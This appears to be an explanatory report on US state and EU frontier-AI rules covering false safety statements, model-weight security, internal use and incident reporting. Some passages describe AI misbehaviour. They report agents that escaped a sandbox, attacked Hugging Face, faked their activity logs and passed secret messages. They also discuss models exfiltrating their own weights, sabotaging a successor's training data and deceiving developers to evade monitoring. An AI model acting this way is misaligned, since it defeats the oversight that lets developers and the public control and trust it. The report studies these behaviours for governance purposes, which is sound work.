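The company with the hospital test is about to release another model. The model's system card contains the sentence "This model cannot break into our test hospital network without human help." An attack on real hospitals could seriously injure more than 50 people, so the sentence concerns catastrophic risk.

Suppose first that the model broke in during six of the company's 200 test runs, and that the safety team told a senior manager, who approved the statement anyway. The statement is false, and the company knew it. It is also material, because a successful break-in triggers the precautions in the company's framework. If the company released the model without those precautions, it also violated its framework, which the penalty clause lists as a separate failure.

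Now suppose the model failed all 200 times, and an outside evaluator repeated the test with the same result. Four months after release, a security researcher gives the model better software tools, and the model breaks in. The sentence was wrong from the start, but the exception would probably protect the company because it believed the sentence and had tested carefully.

The exception depends on how thoroughly the company tested the model and what it knew. If it had run the test only 20 times, it might have been just as honest, but "cannot" would have been harder to defend, because a model that breaks in on one attempt in ten has about a 12 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The claim would also have been hard to defend if an engineer had warned that the test software kept crashing and nobody had looked into it. The exception would not cover the company's sales staff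 if they repeated the sentence after hearing of the researcher's result.

The company could have avoided the problem by writing, "In 200 attempts with the tools we provided, the model did not break in." That sentence would have remained true after the researcher's discovery.

### Small developers and the missing penalty

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about risk, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a frontier model, then falsely announces that the model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. The start-up has broken SB 53, but the attorney general cannot collect a penalty under that law. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois Act have the same gap.

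California's legislators may have intended this, since their findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But that aim does not explain why they extended the ban to small developers at all.

Other California law probably fills part of the gap. The attorney general could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, treating the breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice. He could seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and ask a judge to order the start-up to stop making the claim.

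The start-up could reply that the legislature chose to spare small developers and that the state should not use another statute to get around that choice. This argument is stronger against a penalty than against a court order, because SB 53's penalty clause covers only monetary penalties.

Private plaintiffs can also use the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the practice. Nonprofits are now testing how broadly the law applies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four groups seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing attacks by AI agents that had escaped human control.

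New York's attorney general has a comparable power under Executive Law section 63(12), which allows suits against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law. Illinois would probably have to use its general consumer fraud law and show that the start-up had deceived people in the course of trade.

### Consumer protection law

Companies could face legal action for false safety claims even when their frameworks were voluntary. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices.

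The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and good faith is no defense, so federal consumer law is stricter than the state AI laws on this point. But it also requires that the statement matter to consumers. A company accused of misreporting a bioweapons test could argue that its customers wanted help with writing and coding and never considered the test. It could not use this argument under SB 53, which does not require any effect on consumers.

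The FTC is investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, under its consumer protection powers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the agency demanded documents from both companies (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). The demands covered security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to an Axios source cited in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

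The FTC could use the marketing materials and the incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency had since widened the inquiry and also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands for evidence are not accusations, and the FTC may find that neither company deceived anyone.

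States have gone further and filed lawsuits. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company had aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

In its November suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's Office likewise alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances about monitoring and secure testing. These assurances resemble the claims about risk management that SB 53 covers, but the state can challenge them under older law without proving that they concerned catastrophic risk.

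### Securities law

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, protects investors by forbidding materially false statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. It also forbids omissions that make other statements misleading. The rule applies to both private companies and companies listed on a stock exchange.

Suppose the hospital-test company hides the six break-ins while selling shares. An investor could argue that disclosing them would have lowered the share price, because the company would have had to delay the release or restrict it to vetted customers. The investor would also have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

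If the company makes the claim in the registration statement for a public share offering, investors can generally sue it under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving intent. Because they can recover their losses, a large fall in the share price could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

| Law | Whose view decides whether the falsehood matters | Can an honest, reasonable mistake break it? | Who can sue |
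|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Undefined, but probably the public and officials | No | State attorney general |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Consumers | Yes | FTC |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors | No | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who traded |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Investors | Yes, for the company selling shares | Investors who bought |

Courts often dismiss securities claims based on vaguely optimistic statements, such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Such statements will probably also be hard to challenge under the state AI laws, since an attorney general can't easily prove them false.

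### Will companies say less?

Liability for false statements gives companies a reason to publish less, because an attorney general can check a precise claim, while a company that makes no claim is hard to accuse of lying. System cards often contain much more than the law requires, so a cautious lawyer could recommend many cuts. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their disclosures but does not require them to.

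Several things limit this effect. A large developer has to summarize its risk assessments and their results, so it cannot stay silent about them. The good-faith exception protects developers who make mistakes despite taking care, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. These companies also published long system cards when consumer and securities law already exposed them to lawsuits.

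The bans may therefore change how companies word their claims more than how much they publish. Lawyers will prefer "did not break in during our tests" to "cannot break in". Readers would lose little, because the narrower wording describes what the company observed. They would lose more if companies replaced test results with general assurances.

The bans give companies little reason to hide bad news, because an accurate warning does not break them. The older laws may give them more reason to. In its complaint, California argues that OpenAI knew the danger because it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The nonprofits also cite company leaders' warnings in their suit, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). A company that publishes fewer warnings gives plaintiffs less to quote. Large developers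 can cut their warnings only as far as the required summaries allow, but a small developer can leave catastrophic risk out of its transparency report.

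## What must companies disclose about protecting model weights?

When a company sells access to a model over the internet, the model stays on the company's servers. The company filters every request and can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without these controls, and the company cannot recall the stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can train the copy further until it stops refusing.

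Most of the other safeguards in a framework depend on weight security. METR notes that measures against misuse work only while the developer keeps the weights secure, and Magic gave the same reason for emphasizing security in its policy.

### What the state clause covers

Weight security is the seventh of the ten topics in the state laws. SB 53, as archived by AGORA, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

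SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The word clearly excludes weights that a company has published for anyone to download. It is less clear whether it covers a model that customers use through a website while the weights stay on the company's servers. The more sensible reading is that those weights are still unreleased, because the company has released only access to the model. But SB 53 also requires a transparency report to give a model's "release date", meaning the day it launches, and a company could argue that its weights stop being "unreleased" on that day. The clause would then protect models in development but not those already on sale, although a thief could use the weights of either equally well.

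The phrase "internal or external parties" covers employees, contractors and executives as well as outside hackers. Insiders need separate precautions because they may already have passwords and a legitimate reason to be in the building. A model that transfers its own weights probably doesn't count as a "party", since the word normally means a person or an organization. SB 53's clause on internal use addresses models that get around oversight.

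"Modification" covers tampering, such as an engineer secretly retraining a model to ignore one kind of cyberattack, even if nothing leaves the company. The clause does not mention unauthorized use. An intruder who runs the model on the company's own machines has neither modified nor transferred the weights.

The law sets no minimum level of security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company that accurately described weak security would still have addressed the topic. New York's "in detail" wording requires a fuller description but not stronger protection. The states do add a duty to adhere to the framework, including its security practices.

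### Five levels of security

To judge a company's description of its security, a reader needs to know which attackers the company is trying to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, ranks security by the attackers it can stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
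| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organizations |
| 5 | Those organizations' top-priority operations |

Google DeepMind's voluntary framework pairs capability thresholds with these levels, so that the company strengthens its security as its models become more dangerous. The version METR reproduced in December 2025 recommends level 2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that could accelerate AI research to a specified degree, and level 4 for models that could automate that research.

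Google DeepMind's newer *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes.

Under the December text, Google DeepMind could accept a model's risk without reaching the recommended security level if it judged the security adequate for another reason, such as that it matched the security of other models with similar abilities. The company also wrote that the field as a whole had to adopt level 4.

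Anthropic has moved further from fixed pairings of capability thresholds and security standards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Once a model reached the threshold for help with weapons, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The listed attackers included organized criminals, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. If Anthropic could not meet the standard, even with interim measures, it would delete the weights.

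Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the February 2026 revision as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. Its industry recommendations, but not its own plans, include security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could help expert teams make novel biological weapons or could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps a separate section for industry-wide recommendations.

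Anthropic reasons that the danger depends on what all developers do. If two companies have equally capable models and only one protects its weights well, a thief will steal from the other. The argument is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief who wants the most capable model can steal it only from that company. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

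Anthropic also dropped its lists of required controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid". A fixed list can become outdated because security techniques change quickly, but outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument that security is good enough.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework still ties security to capability, but it doesn't use RAND's security levels. According to the passages METR reproduced, a model at the "High" capability level requires six kinds of security practice, including access management and auditing. A model at the "Critical" level requires further controls during development. These requirements describe the kinds of security work OpenAI will do, but not which attackers that work should stop.

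### What the EU Code requires

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories not just to describe their security but to protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release acceptable (Commitment 6). The duty lasts until the signatory publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so it covers models already on sale.

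The signatory first sets a "Security Goal", in which it specifies the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code describes the outsiders as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the company. RAND describes its level 3 attackers in almost the same terms, so the Code's minimum is close to that level. The Code's definition of insiders includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

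An appendix lists security objectives and a specific measure for each. A signatory may replace any measure with one that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in the model report it sends to the AI Office. The report must also describe the Security Goal, every security measure and how far the measures follow guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

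The Code lets signatories phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, and several measures apply only "as appropriate". Commitment 6 also exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, more older closed models will become exempt. The state laws have no such exemption.

### What the published frameworks reveal

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan is a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said it covers "how we protect model weights", while the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the recommendation of level 4 security, remains voluntary.

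OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. Its list of security measures uses nearly the same headings as the Code's appendix.

| Purpose | Measure listed in the EU Code | OpenAI's public description |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of copies | A secure registry of every device and location that stores weights | No registry mentioned |
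| Protect stored weights | At least 256-bit encryption, with keys on a dedicated security chip | Encryption "at rest and in transit" |
| Limit access | Approval only for people and software that need it, checked at least every six months | Authorized personnel only, with "regular review" |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks and training | Screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity |
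| Stop a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments, known as sandboxes | Sandboxes, with outbound connections restricted by default |
| Check the defenses | Outside reviews, simulated attacks and rewards for reporting flaws, where appropriate | Simulated attacks, outside audits and security certification |

OpenAI names real controls, including a requirement that several people approve access to weights. An attorney general could check whether the company had followed that rule. But OpenAI does not set a RAND level, say which outside attackers it expects to stop, or tie stronger security to the risk tiers elsewhere in the document. The certificates it cites, such as ISO 27001, show that a company manages information security systematically, but not that it could keep out a particular kind of attacker.

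OpenAI wrote its security section in general terms and marked nothing in it as redacted. SB 53 makes this easier than redacting, because a company that leaves the detail out from the start avoids the duties that come with a redaction.

Other developers' policies varied just as widely in the weeks before SB 53 took effect. The passages METR collected in December 2025 include these:

- xAI stated that its security was sufficient to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information.
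- NVIDIA promised to restrict access to essential staff at first and "ensure rigorous security protocols are in place".
- Meta promised protection for its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

If these companies use the same language in their legal frameworks, xAI will face the greatest legal risk. A theft by an ordinary criminal gang would be evidence that xAI's statement was wrong, although the good-faith exception might protect the company from liability for the statement itself. NVIDIA could call almost any serious effort "rigorous", and Meta could argue that a stronger precaution would have cost too much.

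### How much should a company publish?

Disclosing some security details would help a thief. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes. At one megabyte per second, copying would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic can explain how this defense works without making theft much easier, because a thief who knows about the limit still has to copy the same amount of data. But if it also published the transfer speed that triggers an alarm, a thief could stay just below it.

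Companies can therefore keep settings, alarm levels and unrepaired weaknesses secret and still publish which attackers they aim to stop, who tested the defenses and whether the defenses passed. Publishing even this carries some risk, because a company that claims only level 2 security tells foreign intelligence agencies that they could probably get in. But those agencies can probe the company's defenses themselves, which customers and legislators usually cannot do.

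A specific security standard lets outsiders question whether a company meets it. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, critics questioned whether Anthropic met its own ASL-3 standard. They argued that powerful insiders at the cloud providers whose machines run Anthropic's models might be able to reach the weights. An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy's scope and pointed to a May 2025 amendment.

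The exchange showed that readers had understood the standard differently from the company, and that Anthropic had left a possible route to the weights out of its promise. It did not settle whether the weights were safe. A promise of "rigorous security protocols" would have been too vague for anyone to have that argument.

The best argument for secrecy supports giving sensitive details to a regulator but not to the public. The EU Code follows that approach by requiring a full report for the AI Office and a summary for everyone else. California has no equivalent for weight security. No agency automatically receives the unredacted framework, so when a company publishes only generalities, state officials usually know no more than the public.

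### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose a contractor at the company with the hospital test copies the weights of its newest model onto a portable drive and sells them to a criminal group abroad. The company discovers the theft on 1 March. So far, the criminals have not used the model.

The company does not have to report this theft under SB 53. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the definitions in New York and Illinois contain the same condition. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not require a report either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

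The answer could change if the model had stolen its own weights, because deceiving the developer can be reportable without any injury, but only when the model does it rather than a human thief.

California's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight theft that leads to "damage to, or loss of, property".

| What follows the theft | Critical safety incident under the reporting rules? | Under the whistleblower chapter? |
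|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | Unclear |
| The criminals use the model to steal $300 million from banks | No | Yes |
| They use it to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes |

The first row is unclear because the chapter does not specify whether a company loses property when it still has its weights but has lost their secrecy. In the second row, the bank losses are too small to qualify separately as harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than $1 billion in damage if few people are hurt.

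The broader definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not require anyone to report. A security engineer at the company would probably be protected. The engineer could go to the attorney general about a violation of SB 53, or if they had reasonable cause to believe that the theft created a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

The company may well have committed a violation too. If its framework promised that two people would approve every copy of the weights, and the contractor made this one alone, the company probably failed to follow its framework. The attorney general could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt. But without a report or a whistleblower, he might never learn of the theft.

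If the company has signed the EU Code, it must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of the incident, which means by 6 March. The deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", and applies even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that a breach occurred. The initial report describes what happened, what harm resulted and how the company is responding. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

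A signatory would find it hard to use the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" to avoid reporting weight theft. That definition lists harms such as death, serious injury and serious damage to property, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. But the Code expressly names weight theft and gives it a separate deadline from those for death and property damage. The signatory would also have to argue that losing control of a highly valuable secret did not seriously harm its property.

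Under California's injury requirement, companies don't have to report minor lapses, such as an employee saving weights to the wrong laptop. The Assembly Committee's analysis lists the requirement among changes that answered opponents' concerns, describing certain incident categories as narrowed to events "that actually result in harm". But the state may learn of a theft only after someone has used the model to hurt people, when it is too late to warn hospitals. Anthropic's proposed legislation would remove the requirement and treat any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

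## What do the laws require for AI models used inside the company?

The state laws require frameworks to address the internal use of models, and they require large developers to send the government confidential summaries of the risks from that use. These requirements fill a gap left by rules that apply only at release. A developer's most capable model is often one it has not yet released, and staff already test it, write code with it and use it for research on the next model. SB 53's transparency report is due only at release, so it comes after this period, and a developer never has to publish one for a model it keeps for itself.

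### Why internal use is risky

A company can run a model internally without the filters it applies for customers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off those filters for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, to measure how well its models could hack. The models that escaped the sandbox included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that was unreleased at the time.

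Inside the company, a model may also have access that no customer could give it. Anthropic's February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy warns of sabotage by a model that a major AI company uses extensively. Such a model could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. For instance, a model that checks its successor's training data could let through examples that teach the successor to hide mistakes, then mark the data as clean.

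Internal use could also speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Ziosi and colleagues list AI that fully automates AI research among the challenges California still has to address.

### What voluntary frameworks promised

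METR did not list internal use among the nine parts it found common in voluntary frameworks. Companies that covered it mostly did so through their thresholds for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. OpenAI required safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level, and in its April 2025 framework it also called for tests of major agents used only internally. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds.

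These promises applied only to models that reached a high level of ability. A company could use a model below that level throughout its business without telling anyone how it had judged the risk.

### Two topics in the framework

The fourth of the ten topics in the state laws is how a company reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The tenth is how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

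The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads SB 53 as requiring a company to explain, before extensive internal use of a model, which assessments and mitigations it has in place and why it thinks they are adequate. The law's text requires somewhat less, because a company must describe its approach to the review but does not have to publish its reasoning for each decision.

None of the three laws defines "extensively". Suppose the company with the hospital test gives a new model to only 12 engineers, who run 5,000 copies day and night to write training code with little supervision. Another company lets all its staff use a model to draft emails. The first use is probably riskier, so a sensible definition would include how much work the model does and what it can access, as well as how many people use it.

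A company can define "extensive" internal use in its own framework, and it has good reason to, because a vague definition leaves the decision to a court. But it could define the term so narrowly that the review rarely happens. The tenth topic limits the benefit of doing so, because it covers all internal use.

SB 53 also does not settle whether testing an unfinished model counts as "use." The better reading is probably that a company uses a model whenever it runs it, whatever the purpose, since a model that evades oversight poses the same dangers in each case. But the statute lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as different sources of catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that such testing is development and that the tenth topic does not cover it. On that reading, the topic would not cover the OpenAI test.

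To address oversight, a framework might describe who can give a model access to training code, which actions need human approval, and how the company monitors what the model does. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble. Logs help only if the model cannot alter them, so a framework that relies on logs should explain how the company protects them. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs and left one another secret messages, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

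### The confidential summaries

The framework describes a company's general approach, while the summaries cover the assessments it has made. According to AGORA's copy, SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting ..." California and New York differ in how much control the government has over the timing of the summaries and in what officials may do with them.

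| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Default interval | Three months | Three months |
| Choosing another schedule | The developer sets any reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing | The developer requests a reasonable schedule, and the office must agree |
| Who in the office may read a summary | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff with authorization |
| Sharing with other agencies | The clause on sharing reports does not mention summaries | The office may share them and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
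| Access under public records law | None | None |
| The office's annual report | Covers incidents only | May include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models |

The schedule matters because a company may use a model internally for only a few months before releasing it. Suppose the hospital-test company starts using a model in January, assesses its risk that month and releases it in June. On the default schedule, California would receive a summary by about the end of March, while the model was still internal. If the company chose to file once a year, the summary might arrive in December, six months after release.

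California's attorney general could argue that a yearly schedule is not "reasonable" when companies replace their models so quickly, but only after the company had set the schedule. New York's office can refuse the schedule, and the default of three months then applies.

The laws do not specify what a summary must contain or how long it must be. A company could describe the model, the tests, the results and the remaining risk, or write two paragraphs concluding that the risk is low. The bans on false or misleading statements still apply, because they cover statements to an agency as well as to the public. If the company knew of a serious problem and told the office that internal use posed no significant risk, it would break the law.

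### Does anything require an assessment?

A company must summarize only the assessments it has made. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a separate clause requiring a company to assess internal use at fixed times or before it starts using a new model, and neither requires a company that has made no assessment to report that fact.

The obligation to assess risk from internal use comes indirectly, through the framework. The tenth topic includes "assessing" this risk, so a framework has to describe some way to do it. Once the company publishes its method, the adherence duty requires the company to follow it, and each assessment then leads to a summary.

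How much this requires depends on the company's wording.

| Wording in the framework | Assessments the company must make |
|---|---|
| "We will assess every new model before staff use it" | One for each model |
| "We will assess internal use every three months" | Four a year |
| "We will assess internal use when we consider the risk significant" | Possibly none |

An attorney general could object that the third version makes the filing schedule pointless, because legislators who expected companies to go years without an assessment would have been unlikely to choose a three-month interval. That is a fair argument about intent, but the words "any assessment" favor the company. New York's attorney general could make the stronger argument that such a brief sentence does not describe "in detail" how the company handles the risk.

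Companies don't have to report that they made no assessment, which makes enforcement harder. If the Office of Emergency Services receives nothing from a company for six months, the company may have chosen a longer schedule, made no assessments, or broken the law. The office would know about a longer schedule, because the company has to communicate it in writing. To tell whether the company made no assessments or broke the law, the office would have to ask the company or hear from an employee.

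The summary duty also covers voluntary assessments. If a safety team studies whether an internal model could sabotage its successor, and the study amounts to an assessment of catastrophic risk, the company must summarize it even if its framework didn't require the study. This gives the state more information, but it may also make cautious lawyers reluctant to approve such studies.

### Secrecy

California legislators originally intended more of this information to be public. An amendment listed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

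Keeping the summaries confidential has advantages. If published, an honest summary might show competitors what an unreleased model can do, or show attackers a weakness in the company's monitoring. A company that expects journalists to read its summary would probably also write a less candid one. But outside researchers cannot point out a weak test they have never seen, so the value of the summaries depends on whether the officials who read them have the expertise to recognize a bad assessment and the power to respond.

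California's sharing rules may make a response harder. The law expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but this permission does not mention the summaries. The office might still show a summary to the attorney general if it decides he has a "specific need to know". He could also demand a copy from the company in an investigation. The New York State Senate's text of that state's law explicitly allows New York's office to share summaries and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law.

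The secrecy applies only to the agencies, so companies may still publish their own assessments. Some of the content may also become public when a company releases the model, because the transparency report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the company made of that model under its framework. Read literally, this requirement includes assessments of internal use, though a company could argue that the amendment was meant to keep those out of public reports. A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it never releases.

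### The EU Code and Anthropic's Risk Reports

The EU Code demands more of a company's decisions before release than the state laws do. Under the AI Office's text, a signatory must base its decision to proceed with a model's development, sale or use on whether the risks are acceptable, and must apply appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's life. A framework written under the state laws could describe a careful review of internal use and still allow the company to continue after a bad result.

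The Code is less demanding about when the company must report. A signatory commits to send its full risk report on a model, the Model Report, before placing the model on the European market. If it uses the model internally from January and starts selling it there in September, the AI Office may not see the report until September. California could have received two summaries by then. If the company never puts the model on the European market, this reporting commitment does not apply.

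Whether the AI Act itself covers such a model is less certain. Recital 97 of the Act's preamble excludes some models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act's research exemption, however, suggests that such a model may not be covered, which is why the summer break-outs raised doubts about the Act's scope.

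Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports offer the public more information than either system. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised a report every three to six months covering all its public models. The reports would also cover any internal model that Anthropic judged to pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, this includes any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Within 30 days of deciding that an internal model qualifies, Anthropic would publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk analysis. The next full report would include a review of the decision to start using the model.

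Each report describes the evidence on a model's abilities and behavior, the mitigations, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may redact the public version, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but gives the unredacted version to its regular-clearance staff. Many employees can therefore notice if the public version leaves out something important.

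The main weakness is that Anthropic decides which internal models qualify, and the 30-day period starts only when it has decided. The promise is also voluntary. Anthropic keeps its framework for SB 53 in a separate document, so dropping the Risk Reports would breach the duty to follow that framework only if the document also promised them. However, if a Risk Report assesses catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, from internal use, Anthropic would have to send California a summary of the assessment.

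### What companies have filed

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts the summaries through a secure portal, linked from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. On the default schedule, three filing periods had ended by early December 2026, but neither the number of summaries nor any account of what officials did with them had become public. The office's first annual report, due in January 2027, may not include this information, because the law only requires it to cover incidents.

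Legislators have also had trouble finding out whether companies are complying. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Even so, a company could have sent every summary on time without her committee being able to see one.

The Hugging Face attack could have tested the system. If OpenAI had assessed the risk of running hacking tests without filters, and that counted as an assessment of internal use, officials might have had a summary before the attack or soon after it. At the hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack fell below the threshold for an incident report. Mission Local's account does not mention whether the office received a summary from OpenAI.

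The attack has increased support for stronger rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted California to toughen it. In November, a state report recommended independent safety testing during training and development and after release. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the recommendations also include more transparency about automated AI research and a state power to limit AI that designs its own successors. If legislators adopted the testing recommendation, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny of an internal model by choosing not to assess it.

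## What must companies report to government, and how fast?

Voluntary frameworks promised governments very little, and those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI set no deadlines for reporting. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it would notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard for ordinary models. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached one of the company's thresholds and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. xAI said it might call law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat.

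Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's promises depended on what a model could do, whereas the state laws require companies to report certain incidents within a fixed time. The laws don't separately require companies to tell an agency that a model has reached a dangerous capability. However, such a finding should appear in a large developer's public report on a released model or in its confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

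### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, covering four kinds of event. Every frontier developer must report these incidents, including those too small to be legally required to have a framework.

Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

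Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts, but the laws set no minimum for that harm. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and kills 20 people. The company could argue that no catastrophic risk materialized, because the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attorney general could reply that the risk was of a larger massacre, and that it materialized with fewer victims than it might have had. The company's reading fits the text better. The definition's alternative threshold is $1 billion in damage, and in New York and Illinois a fall in share value does not count toward it.

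Companies must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. A single minor injury is enough. If an escaped agent shuts down a factory and causes $800 million in losses, the company does not have to report it under this clause unless the shutdown also hurts someone, such as a worker who breaks a wrist. The laws do not define "loss of control".

A model's deception of its own developer is the only event that a company must report even if nobody has come to harm. Three conditions apply:

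- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out this behavior;
- the way it did so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A model that edits its activity log to hide an attack it is preparing could meet all three conditions, but one that lies to a customer does not meet the first.

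### The deadlines

The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
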